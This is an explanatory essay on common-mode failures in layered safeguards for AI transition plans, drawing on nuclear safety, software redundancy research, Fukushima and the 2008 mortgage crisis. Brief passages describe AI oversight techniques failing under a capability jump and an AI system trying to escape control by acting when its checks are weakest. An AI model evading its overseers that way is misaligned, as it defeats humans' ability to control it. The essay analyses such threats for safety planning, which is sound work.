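# Common-mode failures in AI transition plans: how one shock can disable several safeguards at once

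## What is a common-mode failure in an AI transition plan?

A transition plan is a published account of how governments or companies should get from today's AI to superintelligent AI without a catastrophe. Superintelligent AI is AI that is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks, as defined in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). Transition plans usually combine several safeguards, or layers, so that if one fails, another may still prevent or limit the harm. A common-mode failure occurs when a single cause defeats several safeguards at once.

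A simplified plan might have four safeguards. First, the United States and China have agreed to develop AI slowly, and each has some way to verify that the other is keeping the agreement. Second, the frontier developers (the few companies that build the most capable models) guard their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who copies the weights has the model. Third, the public supports the restrictions, which makes it politically possible to keep them. Fourth, the leading developer is six months ahead of its nearest rival and can use that time for safety work. The verified agreement comes from *AI 2040*, an AI Futures Project scenario better known as Plan A, in which action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group offers the scenario as a recommendation rather than a forecast.

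Now suppose that superintelligence is one year away when everyone had planned for five. The agreement suffers because negotiators need time to settle what to inspect and then build the means of inspecting it. The *Executive summary* of hardlyworking1's outline of Plan A puts a long period of negotiation between the first pause in training and the lasting rules. Security suffers because a company needs years of construction, hiring and redesign to keep out a hostile state, and because the weights become more worth stealing as the models improve. Public support may grow, but legislatures still work at their usual pace. The developer's lead is still six months, but it now has to cover safety work that was planned for five years.

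A treaty, a guarded server, a body of opinion and a head start seem very different, and someone who checked them one at a time might well pass all four. But each of them needs time, and the sudden speed-up took that time away. Time is their shared dependency, a condition that several safeguards need in order to work. The speed-up is the shock, an event outside the safeguards that strains several of them at once. Engineers who study nuclear plants similarly distinguish the cause of a failure from the coupling factor, such as a common design or maintenance crew, that spreads it to more than one component. A shock does only local damage when safeguards share no dependency, but a shared dependency can go unnoticed for years if no shock comes.

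Something close to this shock may have begun in November 2026, though people dispute the evidence. On 5 November METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, reported that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, was making progress very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because AI models were helping with the research. Five days later Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, moved their forecasts earlier. They now expect that in 2027 a company will probably be able to build an AI researcher that it would rather keep than the world's best human research team. Before the METR report, the most bullish of them had given even odds that this would happen before 2029. Their forecast helps estimate how much time is left to put the verified agreement in place, but it doesn't show that such a plan must fail, because it assumes no substantial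 deliberate slowdown and the agreement would produce one.

Others are more cautious. Anthropic redacted the most important data, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), so hardly anyone outside can check the estimate. The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of such an AI researcher in 2027 at a little under 50 percent, and considers a plan bad if it needs more time than this or has no fallback in case the crucial events come later. Naam goes further in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, arguing from data on AI use inside OpenAI and Google that AI's performance on real work lags well behind benchmark-based forecasts and that the gap is growing. He used little Anthropic data because the company has not released equally detailed figures, so the optimists and sceptics about speed are partly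 looking at different companies.

### Where defense in depth comes from

Defense in depth means relying on several safeguards so that harm occurs only if all of them fail. Thomas Wellock, the historian of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), traces the military term in NRC's *Defense in Depth* to the First World War, when the French and German armies built deep systems of connected trenches and strong points so that an enemy who broke the front line could still be stopped. *Historical Review and Observations of Defense-in-Depth* (Drouin, Wagner and colleagues, 2016) traces the idea itself to the much older tactic of slowing an advance with many lines instead of one strong one.

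The idea of layered defense reached engineering through the Manhattan Project. The people responsible for the plutonium reactors at Hanford, Washington, feared an explosive release of radiation and set up what they called lines of defense: trained operators, carefully sealed fuel rods, shielding walls, backup cooling and power, and a "last ditch" device that would have destroyed the reactor to save the operators. The phrase "defense in depth" seems to have entered nuclear work in 1958, to describe safety design in Hanford's plutonium extraction processes. In 1965 Glenn Seaborg, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, applied it to civilian reactors in a letter to Congress. The Commission had already used the idea in a 1957 report on reactor accidents, which held that even if the core were destroyed the public would be safe "unless two additional lines of defense were also breached".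 That assurance holds only if whatever destroys the core does not also breach the other two lines.

*How the NRC Uses a Defense-in-Depth Approach Today to Protect the Public* (Drouin, 2016) distinguishes redundancy, independence and diversity. Redundancy means having several pumps where one would do. Independence means that each pump has its own piping and compartment. Diversity means that some pumps run on electric motors and others on steam. A nuclear plant with plenty of redundancy but very little independence or diversity will look well protected on paper.

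An advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) set out the mature, five-level version of the doctrine in *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996). The levels are to prevent abnormal operation, control it if it happens, handle the accidents that the designers foresaw, manage severe accidents that go beyond the design, and protect the people living nearby if radiation escapes. Each level comes into play when the one before it fails, and the group calls their independence a key element. It identifies fires, floods and earthquakes as the events most likely to defeat that independence, because they can cause an accident and disable the means of coping with it at the same time. For a few events, such as the sudden rupture of the reactor vessel, the group acknowledges that independent levels may not be feasible and relies instead on better materials, regular inspection and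 wider margins. It also says that having several layers does not justify running the plant with one of them missing, a rule that planners in other fields could adopt.

The best-known picture of the doctrine is the psychologist James Reason's Swiss cheese model. Each safeguard is a slice of cheese, and its holes are the conditions in which it fails. An accident gets through only where the holes in all the slices line up. The model assumes that every layer fails sometimes, so nobody has to prove that any one of them is sound. It also draws attention to where the holes are rather than how large they are, since ten slices with their holes in the same place stop no more than one slice does. The usual drawing can mislead because it places the holes at random, and holes that share a cause are not randomly placed.

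Google DeepMind and OpenAI both appeal to defense in depth in describing their approaches to safety. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) think this is better than searching for a single dependable technique, since no known technique is good enough alone. But combining techniques helps less when they fail under the same conditions, and not at all when their weak spots are identical.

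### Four kinds of joint failure

In an AI transition plan, a common-mode failure is the loss of several safeguards through one shared cause. Engineering usage varies. *Technical Note*, an article in the journal *Nuclear Safety* on the definition of common-cause failures, reports that no standard definition exists and that the term means different things to different people. The IEC, which standardizes electrical terminology, applies it to failures with a single cause among items that people "would otherwise" have considered independent. The IAEA keeps "common mode failure" for the narrower case in which the components also fail in the same manner, as when two identical valves both jam shut. Plans for AI need the wider sense, because a treaty and a server break in such different ways that they could hardly ever suffer a common-mode failure in the narrower one. The wider sense covers four situations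 that are easy to confuse but call for different repairs.

A single point of failure is a component whose loss ends the whole function. OscarD (2025), in *When is defense in depth unhelpful?*, gives the example of a security system whose alarms, cameras and digital locks all run off one power supply. A wiring diagram shows this kind of fault, and a second power supply fixes it. Outside scrutiny of frontier developers has a similar weakness. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic to produce the November report, but according to Mother Jones, such access is at the discretion of company policies. If Anthropic withdrew its permission, this source of evidence would disappear however good the evaluators were. A legal right of access would remove the dependence on the company's permission.

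A common cause is an event or condition that makes several components fail even though each has its own parts. For example, a flood can disable two pumps in the same basement even if they have separate power and separate pipes. Neither pump is at fault, and a third pump in that basement would fail too. *Common cause failures*, a chapter in a University of Idaho textbook, describes such failures as creating a single point of failure. That is a fair description of the effect, but it suggests the wrong repair, since the pumps need different rooms or different designs.

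For AI, one candidate is a capability jump, a gain in ability much larger or faster than the designers allowed for. Dung and Mai list it among the failure modes that many techniques may share, because a technique can keep a model safe up to some level of ability and stop working above it. Many developers train models on human raters' judgments. A proposed method, debate, has two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. Debate should make the judge's task easier, but both methods need a person who can still tell a good answer from a bad one.

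In a cascade, one safeguard fails and its failure brings down the next. The IAEA counts unintended cascades among the possible common causes because a single event starts them. The distinction still matters to planners because a cascade takes time, so someone may be able to interrupt it. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* describes a cascade that could follow from a slowdown. If the US–China deal held for some years and then broke down, the race to superintelligence would be much faster and more dangerous than if there had never been a deal. The collapse would leave every safeguard that depends on slow progress worse off than before.

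How much a broken deal should worry someone depends on how dangerous they think the AI race would be without any deal. If they think the race is already 99 percent likely to end in human extinction, the extra speed from a broken deal adds little risk. If they put the risk at 10 percent because they expect a shortage of computing power to keep progress gradual, a broken deal could greatly increase it by setting off a runaway acceleration that would not otherwise have happened. Plan A's Mutually Assured Compute Destruction is meant to interrupt this chain of events by leaving each side able to destroy the other's AI computing hardware.

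In the fourth situation, an intelligent opponent, unlike a flood, looks for a weakness that the layers share and attacks there. OscarD argues that no quantity of consumer-grade firewalls, anti-virus software and access controls will stop a powerful state's hackers who know of a software flaw that the defenders don't. Each extra weak layer does little to hinder an attacker that strong, and one highly secure layer would protect better. Model weights behind many ordinary layers of security are vulnerable in this way. Any set of checks on an AI system may be too, if the system is more capable than the people who designed the checks.

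A commenter on the post, zeshen, objected that safety engineers do not treat defense in depth as a choice between many weak barriers and one strong one, and that adding a second barrier is an improvement however good the first looks. OscarD replied that budgets are limited, so the choice is real. The objection holds up well for pumps and pipes, where nothing is searching for a path through the holes in the barriers, but it is weaker for AI, where OscarD expects the adversary will often be a superhuman AI or a formidable state.

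A single event can belong to more than one of these kinds. Faster AI progress would be a common cause, because it would directly strain the four safeguards of the simplified plan. If one government then left the agreement for fear of losing the race, that would also start a cascade.

Few people have studied how far AI safeguards share failure modes. Dung and Mai compared seven techniques for making AI systems safe against seven failure modes, and knew of no earlier work devoted to the question. They tentatively concluded that the techniques share many failure modes, with notable variation between techniques. Their comparison covered only ways of training and designing models, and left out monitoring, safety evaluations and governance. Transition plans also depend heavily on safeguards outside that scope, such as agreements between rival states, the security of weights, political will and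 a lead over competitors. Whether those safeguards are independent, or one event can defeat them together, is still an open question.

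## How much protection do layers give when their failures are linked?

Suppose each of the four safeguards in the simplified plan has a 20 percent chance of failing during the years that matter. The chance that all four fail could then be anywhere from zero, if the failures never all coincide, to 20 percent, if the safeguards always fail together.

The usual calculation assumes that the failures are independent, which means that learning that one safeguard has failed doesn't change the odds for the others. The chances then multiply:

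P(all four fail) = 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.0016

That is 0.16 percent, or one chance in 625. Dung and Mai give a more extreme example with ten safety techniques that each fail 10 percent of the time. All ten fail together once in ten billion times if their failures are independent, and 10 percent of the time if their failures are perfectly correlated.

Without independence, each chance has to take account of the failures that have already happened. Let A be the failure of the agreement, B the failure of security around the model weights, C the loss of public support and D the loss of the developer's lead. Then:

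P(A, B, C and D) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B) × P(D given A, B and C)

This formula holds whether or not the safeguards' failures are linked. Independence is the special case in which "given A" makes no difference. So a planner who multiplies the four individual chances is assuming, for instance, that the weights are no easier to steal if the agreement has collapsed.

### One shock and four layers

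The following numbers are invented to show the arithmetic. A shock, such as a sudden speed-up in AI progress, has a 10 percent chance of arriving. If it arrives, each layer fails with probability 90 percent. To keep each layer's overall failure rate at 20 percent, the layer must fail about 12.2 percent of the time when there is no shock, because 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.122 = 0.2. Apart from the shock, nothing links the layers. The chance that all four fail is then:

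P(all four fail) = 0.1 × 0.9⁴ + 0.9 × 0.122⁴ = 0.0656 + 0.0002 = 0.0658

That is about 6.6 percent, some 41 times the figure for independent layers, although no layer has become less reliable on average.

The difference arises because each layer is more likely to fail when the earlier ones have failed. The first layer fails 20 percent of the time. The second fails 47 percent of the time when the first has failed, the third 79 percent when the first two have, and the fourth 88 percent when the first three have. Each failure is evidence that the shock has arrived, which raises the chance that the remaining layers will fail.

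| Arrangement | Chance that every layer fails |
|---|---|
| Four independent layers | 0.16% |
| Four layers, all exposed to the shock | 6.6% |
| Five layers, all exposed | 5.9% |
| Three exposed layers and one unexposed | 1.5% |
| Four layers that always fail together | 20% |

Adding a fifth layer exposed to the same shock cuts the risk by only about 10 percent, because that layer fails nine times in ten when the others are failing. An independent fifth layer would cut the risk by 80 percent. Replacing one exposed layer with an unexposed one, which fails 20 percent of the time with or without the shock, cuts the risk by about 77 percent, even though the plan has no more layers and the new layer is no more reliable on average than the old one. It would take about fourteen extra exposed layers to achieve the same reduction.

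Making the layers more reliable in ordinary conditions barely reduces the chance that all four fail. If planners eliminated every failure that happens without the shock, each layer's failure rate would drop from 20 to 9 percent, but the chance that all four fail would drop by only 0.3 percent of its value. If each layer instead held half the time under the shock, that chance would fall by about 90 percent.

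The link is also hard to see in advance, because nine times out of ten the shock doesn't come. Someone who studied only those cases would find that the layers fail independently, and would put the chance of losing all four at about one in 4,500. Their data would be accurate but would leave out the shock, which causes nearly all of the risk.

### How engineers estimate shared causes

Nuclear engineers have the same problem with pumps and valves, but they have real failures to count. Their simplest tool is the beta-factor model. Beta (β) is the share of a part's failures that have a common cause. If Q is the total chance that a part fails, then β × Q is the chance of a failure that takes out its twin as well, and (1 − β) × Q is the chance that it fails alone. Two redundant parts are both lost if each fails on its own or if the common cause strikes:

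P(both fail) = ((1 − β) × Q)² + β × Q

Suppose each pump fails 1 percent of the time and β is 2 percent. Both pumps then fail about 0.03 percent of the time, three times the 0.01 percent that independence would give. If the plant buys better pumps that fail 0.1 percent of the time, and β stays the same, both fail about 0.0021 percent of the time. That is much safer, but it is 21 times what independence would give. As the parts become more reliable, a larger share of the remaining risk comes from the shared cause.

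The beta-factor model is the common-shock example with the 90 percent raised to 100. It treats every shared cause as disabling the whole group, so adding parts can never lower the risk below β × Q. According to the NRC's *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2025), a handbook for the agency's risk analysts, plant operators have largely replaced it with a model in which a shared cause can disable only some of the parts. The NRC still considers the beta-factor model useful where data are scarce or a simple method is enough.

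Engineers estimate these numbers by counting past failures. The NRC's alpha-factor model uses the fractions of failure events in a group that involved exactly one part, exactly two, and so on. For a pair of parts tested in turn, the fraction that involved both equals β. The NRC pays Idaho National Laboratory to keep a database of shared-cause events. An event qualifies only if two or more parts of the same system fail or degrade within a short period, from one shared cause, and not because something outside them broke. Analysts give partial weight to cases where parts were damaged but kept working. They start from an average for all kinds of equipment and adjust it towards the record of the particular part.

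In *CCF Parameter Estimations, 2020 Update*, Ma and Kvarfordt (2022) estimate that a shared cause disables both of two redundant parts in about 2 percent of failure events on average, down from 4 percent in older data. In groups of three, a shared cause disabled all three in about 0.5 percent of failure events, so a third part helps more than the beta-factor model implies. The highest figure was about 15 percent, for the moving screens that keep debris out of a plant's cooling water, when extreme conditions clog them.

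The screens fit a wider pattern in which outside events link parts more tightly than wear does. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared starting averages by type of cause. The shared fraction was two to three times the general average for failures that came from the environment, and about half the general average for failures that began inside a part.

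Even in this field, data are scarce and becoming scarcer. The database has 164 common-cause events for 1997–2001 and 13 for 2017–2020. Having fewer events is good for plant safety but makes estimation harder. Some kinds of pump have no recorded common-cause events, so their estimate is little more than the average for other equipment.

Diverse equipment can still fail together if it has similar parts. In 1998, at the Sequoyah plant in Tennessee, the packing that seals the pump shaft failed in both the motor-driven and the steam-driven pumps of one safety system. The pumps had different power sources but similar seals. The NRC advises its analysts to treat this kind of link as an uncertainty rather than model it explicitly, because there is too little data.

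When one pump fails, the operator will usually test its twin and find that it works. The NRC does not allow analysts to lower their estimate of the chance of a common-cause failure on that basis. A shared cause usually leaves the twin working, so a pass is likely whether or not there is one.

### Separate authors, shared mistakes

Two pumps can wear out at different times, but two copies of a program contain the same bugs and will fail on the same input. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* makes this distinction in its abstract and notes that the success of redundant hardware doesn't automatically extend to design faults. N-version programming was an attempt to get around this problem. Several teams write the same program separately, and the computer runs all the versions and takes the majority answer, in the hope that different teams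 will make different mistakes.

Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program read simulated radar echoes and decided whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students were told not to discuss the project with each other, and they emailed their questions so that nobody would pick up a hint in conversation. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random test cases, because a shared set might have removed the same faults from all of them. The researchers then ran the programs on a million random cases and checked the results against a reference program that had already passed several million.

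Six of the 27 programs never failed, and the worst failed on less than 1 percent of the cases. If the failures had been independent, the individual failure rates imply that two or more programs would have failed on the same case about 127 times in the million. This happened 1,255 times, about ten times as often, and on two cases eight programs failed together. The gap was about 100 standard deviations, and a little over two would have been enough to reject independence at the chosen significance level.

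Contact between students probably doesn't explain the shared failures, since one program from Virginia and one from California, 3,000 miles away, failed together on 325 cases. The researchers found 45 faults in all, and about half of them involved two or more programs. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact mathematics but wrong on a computer that rounds. Others forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in two different ways. Neither mistake came from the specification. The students gave strikingly similar answers when the researchers asked which parts of the problem had been hardest.

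The leading proponent of the method, Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, and several of his former students objected that the experiment had used casual classroom programming, and that a more disciplined process would have removed most of the shared faults. Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, answered that the UCLA group had counted identical faults without testing whether failures coincided more often than chance would predict. Different faults can also cause failures to coincide, and some of the programs had failed on the same inputs because of seemingly unrelated mistakes in different parts of the code. A NASA-led experiment with 20 programs, developed by a method close to UCLA's, also found that failures were not independent. That replication is the best reason to think the result wasn't an artifact of one class.

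Voting among three programs cut failures from about 700 per million cases to about 40, but if the programs had failed independently, the rate would have been only about one per million. Knight and Leveson noted that their result came from one small program and might not extend to others. They objected to reliability claims based on simply multiplying failure rates, but did not conclude that the method was useless.

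Testing can't establish that failures are independent when the promised failure rate is tiny. US aviation rules are usually taken to allow a critical system no more than one failure in a billion hours, which is more than 100,000 years. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at such levels, and that subjective arguments for it aren't strong enough either. The question matters again because language models have made it cheap to write extra versions of a program. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) describes people experimenting with many versions written from one specification. Being cheaper to write doesn't make the versions fail independently.

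### How much of this applies to plans for AI?

The rule for joint failure applies to treaties and servers as much as to pumps, so a plan that gives only the chance that each layer fails omits the most important number, the chance that they all fail together. Safeguards can share weaknesses even when a security team, a group of diplomats and a safety lab design them without consulting each other. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, twenty-seven students wrote programs separately, and some of the programs still failed on the same inputs.

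How tightly AI safeguards are linked is much less clear. In the common-shock example, the failure of one layer raises the next layer's chance of failing to 47 percent. For two pumps in a nuclear plant, a shared cause accounts for about 2 percent of failures. A sceptic could fairly object that the example assumes too strong a link, but the pumps' low figure comes after decades in which operators have deliberately kept redundant equipment apart, staggered tests and modifications, and used different maintenance staff. Nobody has done anything comparable for the layers of an AI plan, and several of them depend on the same lead. It seems reasonable to expect AI safeguards to be more tightly linked than the pumps, though how much more is a guess.

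Engineers' methods for replacing that guess with a measurement need a record of failures, and no one has a record of international AI agreements collapsing or of superintelligent systems escaping their overseers. Even with decades of data, the NRC considers modeling common causes that cross from one system to another to be beyond the current state of practice. Its models cover similar parts doing the same job, and the layers of an AI plan don't fit that description.

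The inputs therefore have to be judgments, and the result depends heavily on them. Suppose each layer still fails 20 percent of the time on average and 90 percent of the time under the shock. If the chance of the shock is 2 percent, all four layers fail together about 1.4 percent of the time. If it is 20 percent, they fail together about 13 percent of the time. Any single figure for the joint risk of a real plan would therefore be falsely precise. But even the lower figure is nine times what independence gives, so we don't need the shock's exact probability to see that multiplying the layers' failure rates understates the risk.

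In the example, the shock weakens all four layers, but a real shock might strengthen one, as when an alarming incident raises public support for restrictions. If one layer failed only 5 percent of the time under the shock, but often enough without it to keep its average at 20 percent, the chance of losing all four would drop from 6.6 to about 0.4 percent. The example also assumes that a single surviving layer is enough to prevent the harm, but public support alone won't stop anyone from copying model weights. If a plan needs at least two of its four layers to hold, it fails about 10 percent of the time in the example, compared with 2.7 percent if the layers were independent.

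The example also leaves out intelligent opponents, such as a foreign intelligence service or an AI system trying to escape control. The 6.6 percent figure averages over times with and without the shock, so it doesn't apply to an opponent who can choose when to act. An opponent who can cause the shock or wait for it can act when each layer is 90 percent likely to fail, and gets past all four about 66 percent of the time.

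## When has one shock defeated several safeguards before?

Single shocks have defeated several safeguards at once when the safeguards depended on the same thing. In 2011 a tsunami cut off nearly all the backup power at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, because much of the equipment stood in low places near the sea. From 2007, falling house prices broke a series of protections for American mortgage investors, because the protections all relied on the same belief about prices. The Great Depression helped to undo several political and financial settlements that depended on economic growth and American credit.

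### Fukushima Daiichi, 2011: a shared location

Nuclear fuel keeps producing heat after a reactor shuts down, so operators have to keep cooling it, and most of the cooling equipment needs electricity. Fukushima Daiichi, a six-reactor plant owned by the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had several sources of electricity. Power lines brought current from the grid. If they failed, 13 diesel generators would take over, with at least two for each reactor, and some reactors could borrow power from their neighbors. Batteries could run instruments and valves for eight hours. Some pumps ran on steam from the reactor and needed only battery power for their controls.

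TEPCO had also added some diversity by cooling three of the generators with air instead of seawater. According to the *Special Report on the Nuclear Accident* (2011) by INPO, the American nuclear industry's safety organization, these generators had their own fuel systems and could power vital equipment after a complete loss of the seawater system.

The earthquake struck at 14:46 on 11 March. The three reactors that were running shut down automatically, and within about three minutes the plant had lost all its outside power. Every backup generator started except one out of service for inspection. Up to this point, defense in depth had worked. The breakwater held back the first tsunami wave at 15:27, but a later one reached 14 to 15 meters. By 15:41, Units 1 to 5 had no alternating current, which runs the large pumps.

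*Overview of the Accident at the Fukushima Dai-ichi Nuclear Power Station*, a chapter of the Japanese government inquiry's interim report, describes the generators one by one, each identified by its reactor's number and a letter.

| Generator | State after the tsunami | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1A, 1B, 2A, 3A, 3B | Lost | Flooded in the basements of the turbine buildings |
| 5A, 5B | Lost | Generators dry, but associated parts flooded |
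| 6A and a third generator at Unit 6 | Lost | Generators dry, but their seawater cooling pumps flooded |
| 4A | Unavailable | Already out of service for inspection |
| 2B, 4B (air-cooled) | Undamaged but useless | Switchgear flooded |
| 6B (air-cooled) | Working | Generator and switchgear both dry |

The inquiry attributed only five of the losses to water reaching the generator. Four others stayed dry but stopped because equipment they needed had flooded, such as the seawater pumps, which stood outdoors 4 meters above sea level.

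At Fukushima Daiichi, the air-cooled generators 2B and 4B needed no seawater and stood on the ground floor of a separate building, where the flood did not damage them. But the switchgear that carried their current to the pumps was below ground. The flood ruined 12 of the plant's 15 high-voltage emergency switchboards, and the three that survived were all at Unit 6. TEPCO had bought generators that did not share the seawater-cooled generators' weaknesses, but it connected them through switchgear that the same flood could disable.

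Generator 6B kept working because it drew no seawater, stood on the ground floor of its own building, and had switchgear that stayed dry. The ground at Units 5 and 6 is also 13 meters above sea level, compared with 10 meters at Units 1 to 4, so the water there was at most about 1.5 meters deep. Operators used 6B to cool Unit 6 and later Unit 5. They had an easier job than their colleagues at the other units because both reactors had been shut down for months and their fuel was producing much less heat.

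Units 1 and 2 then lost battery power because water grounded or damaged the circuits that distributed it. Unit 1 had a cooling system that worked without a pump, but a fail-safe feature closed its valves automatically when they lost power. The inquiry thought it very probable that this had shut off almost all the cooling. At Unit 2, the valves of a steam-driven pump happened to be open when they lost power, so the pump ran uncontrolled for nearly three days. Unit 3's battery panel escaped the flood, and operators cooled the reactor with steam-driven pumps until early on 13 March. The fuel in all three reactors was badly damaged.

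The flood also led to a chain of further failures. TEPCO brought in mobile generators, but workers had hardly any intact switchgear to connect them to. Forty employees dragged a 200-meter cable weighing over a ton through the debris to a surviving panel at Unit 2, and finished at 15:30 on 12 March. Six minutes later, hydrogen from the damaged fuel blew up Unit 1's reactor building. Debris from the explosion damaged the cable, the generator, and the hoses that workers had laid to pump seawater into Units 1 and 2.

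The designers had reasons for treating all this equipment as separate. They had planned for a tsunami of 5.7 meters, which would not have reached a basement in ground 10 meters up. A Japanese regulatory design guide from 1990 said plants did not need to plan for a long loss of alternating current, according to The Japan Times' *Long term power loss not foreseen in nuclear guidelines* (2011), because it assumed that the grid would soon recover or the backups would be enough. IAEA's *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident* adds that nobody had considered a crisis at several reactors on one site at the same time. In such a crisis, a reactor can't borrow power from a neighbor that has also lost it.

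Yukiteru Naka, who had worked on three of the reactors for General Electric, told The Japan Times (2011) that he and many colleagues had wondered since at least the mid-1980s why the generators and batteries were still in the turbine buildings' basements. In PBS's *Was Fukushima an accident waiting to happen*, Yotaro Hatamura, who chaired the government inquiry, gave his impression that nobody at TEPCO thought further about a total loss of power once the government had decided it could be disregarded.

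A parliamentary commission questioned whether the tsunami had caused the loss of one of Unit 1's two emergency power systems. If the earthquake had caused it instead, higher ground would not have been enough to protect the system. Japan's nuclear regulator, the NRA, later concluded that the tsunami was the cause.

### Why did Onagawa survive the same earthquake?

The Onagawa plant, owned by a different company, was about 70 kilometers from the epicenter, while Fukushima Daiichi was nearly 180. Ryu and Meshkati (2014) point out that the two plants had similar reactors and the same regulator, and faced similar conditions on the day. The shaking was stronger at Onagawa, and Okamoto's *Discussion on Station Blackout* (2021) puts the tsunami there at 13 meters. All three of Onagawa's reactors shut down safely. An IAEA (2012) team that inspected the plant called it "remarkably undamaged".

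Height made much of the difference. Onagawa's seawall was nearly 14 meters high, according to the Taipei Times (2012), whereas the one at Fukushima Daiichi could withstand a tsunami of only 5.7 meters. Okamoto notes that the tsunami exceeded the design assumption at all four nuclear plants it struck, so Onagawa's designers had also underestimated it, but they had built well above their own estimate.

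Even so, Onagawa came close to flooding. The earthquake lowered the ground by a meter, leaving the site about a meter above the highest water. Water leaked in through trenches and disabled two of Unit 2's generators, and a fire in a damaged power panel at Unit 1 made it hard to enter the building. But the plant still had one outside power line and its other generators.

### US mortgage securities, 2007–09: a shared assumption

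A mortgage security is a claim on the payments from thousands of home loans that a bank has pooled. Investors had four protections. The issuer divided each pool into ranked slices, called tranches, and the lowest took the first losses. Rating agencies graded each slice, with AAA as the top grade. Insurers promised to pay if the top-rated slices lost money. Finally, the banks that held these securities had capital, which is the owners' money that absorbs losses before depositors and lenders lose anything.

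These protections all depended on house prices not falling across the whole country at once, though they looked separate and different companies ran them under different rules. Prices had fallen badly in single regions, such as Texas in the 1980s, so a pool with loans from many states seemed safe. The protections also depended on one another, since insurers and the capital rules both relied on the ratings. From 2002 an American bank needed about $4 of capital for every $100 of ordinary mortgages it held, but only $1.60 for every $100 of top-rated mortgage securities.

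House prices peaked in 2006 and eventually fell by roughly a quarter nationwide. The lowest tranches failed first. In July 2007 the rating agencies downgraded hundreds of mortgage securities in a few days. By June 2008 the two largest bond insurers, MBIA and Ambac, had lost their top ratings, which reduced the value of every guarantee they had given. In September the government lent $85 billion to the insurer AIG, which had guaranteed tens of billions of dollars of mortgage-related securities. A month later the Treasury offered up to $250 billion to rebuild the banks' capital.

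The default rate of top-rated tranches depends on which ones are counted. A bank creates a collateralized debt obligation (CDO) by buying slices of many mortgage pools, combining them and dividing the result into tranches again. In *The Signal and the Noise* (2012), Nate Silver reports that the rating agency Standard & Poor's had put the chance of an AAA-rated CDO defaulting within five years at 0.12 percent, but about 28 percent defaulted, more than 200 times the predicted rate.

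The securities made directly from mortgages did far better. Ospina and Uhlig (2018), in *Mortgage-Backed Securities and the Financial Crisis of 2008*, found that those rated AAA had lost 2.3 percent on average by 2013. The AAA slices of subprime pools, which held loans to borrowers with poor credit, lost only 0.42 percent. Ospina and Uhlig concede, in a passage quoted in *The AAA tranche of subprime science, revisited* (2018), that even this loss should count as large. But they conclude that the misrating of AAA securities was modest, and they dispute the usual view that bad ratings of mortgage securities were a major factor in the crisis.

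Both sets of figures can be right, as a simplified example shows. In each of 100 mortgage pools, the top-rated slice loses money only if losses exceed 20 percent, while a lower slice absorbs the losses between 4 and 6 percent. A CDO buys the lower slice of all 100 pools and issues its own top-rated claims, which are safe until the CDO has lost 25 percent of its value. If ten pools suffer local trouble and lose 8 percent each, ten of the CDO's slices are wiped out and it loses 10 percent of its value, which leaves its top-rated claims untouched. If house prices fall everywhere and every pool loses 8 percent, all 100 slices become worthless, and so do the CDO's top-rated claims. The top-rated slices of the original pools still lose nothing.

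The original slices held because they had a wide margin against the event that threatened them. The CDO's protection came from diversification, which worked only while the pools failed separately.

The financial system also came under severe strain even though the final losses on mortgage securities were small. NBER's *Evaluating the Role of Credit Ratings in the 2008 Crisis* puts the total loss on mortgage securities without government backing at less than $350 billion through 2013, about 6.5 percent of their value before the crisis. But AIG's customers and the banks' lenders could not wait five years to see how the loans turned out. In 2008, AIG's customers demanded cash as market prices fell, and lenders stopped funding banks that might be holding bad assets.

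Although this assumption was shared, some analysts had estimated what a national fall in house prices would do to subprime pools and thought it unlikely. *Making Sense of the Subprime Crisis* (2008), by Gerardi, Lehnert, Sherlund and Willen, reproduces forecasts made in 2005 by analysts at Lehman Brothers, which went bankrupt in September 2008. The analysts expected the pools to lose about 17 percent if house prices fell 5 percent a year for three years, and they gave this scenario a 5 percent chance.

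### The Great Depression, 1929–34: a shared economic base

The safeguards of the 1920s seemed to have little in common. Under the gold standard, governments promised to exchange their money for a fixed weight of gold, which was supposed to keep currencies stable. The Young Plan, negotiated in 1929, settled the reparations Germany owed for the First World War. Germany had been a parliamentary democracy since 1919. Diplomats were preparing a world disarmament conference, which opened in Geneva in February 1932.

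Central bankers, finance experts, German politicians and diplomats each managed a separate safeguard, but all the safeguards depended partly on American loans. American investors lent to Germany, Germany paid reparations to France and Britain, and those countries repaid their war debts to the United States. The loans also helped German governments pay for public works and social insurance, which made the republic easier to support. Lending began to decline in 1928, and the slump that followed cut trade, tax revenue and employment.

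German parliamentary government broke down first. In March 1930 the governing coalition split over how to pay for unemployment insurance, and the next chancellor, Heinrich Brüning, came to rule largely by presidential emergency decree. In the election that September, the Nazi party went from 12 seats to 107.

The financial settlements collapsed next. The failure of Austria's largest bank in May 1931 started a run that spread to Germany. In June President Hoover proposed suspending reparations and war debts for a year. Germany restricted the movement of money out of the country in July, and Britain left the gold standard in September. At Lausanne in July 1932 the creditors agreed to effectively end reparations. The disarmament conference was still meeting when Hitler became chancellor in January 1933. He withdrew Germany from it that October, and it faded out in 1934.

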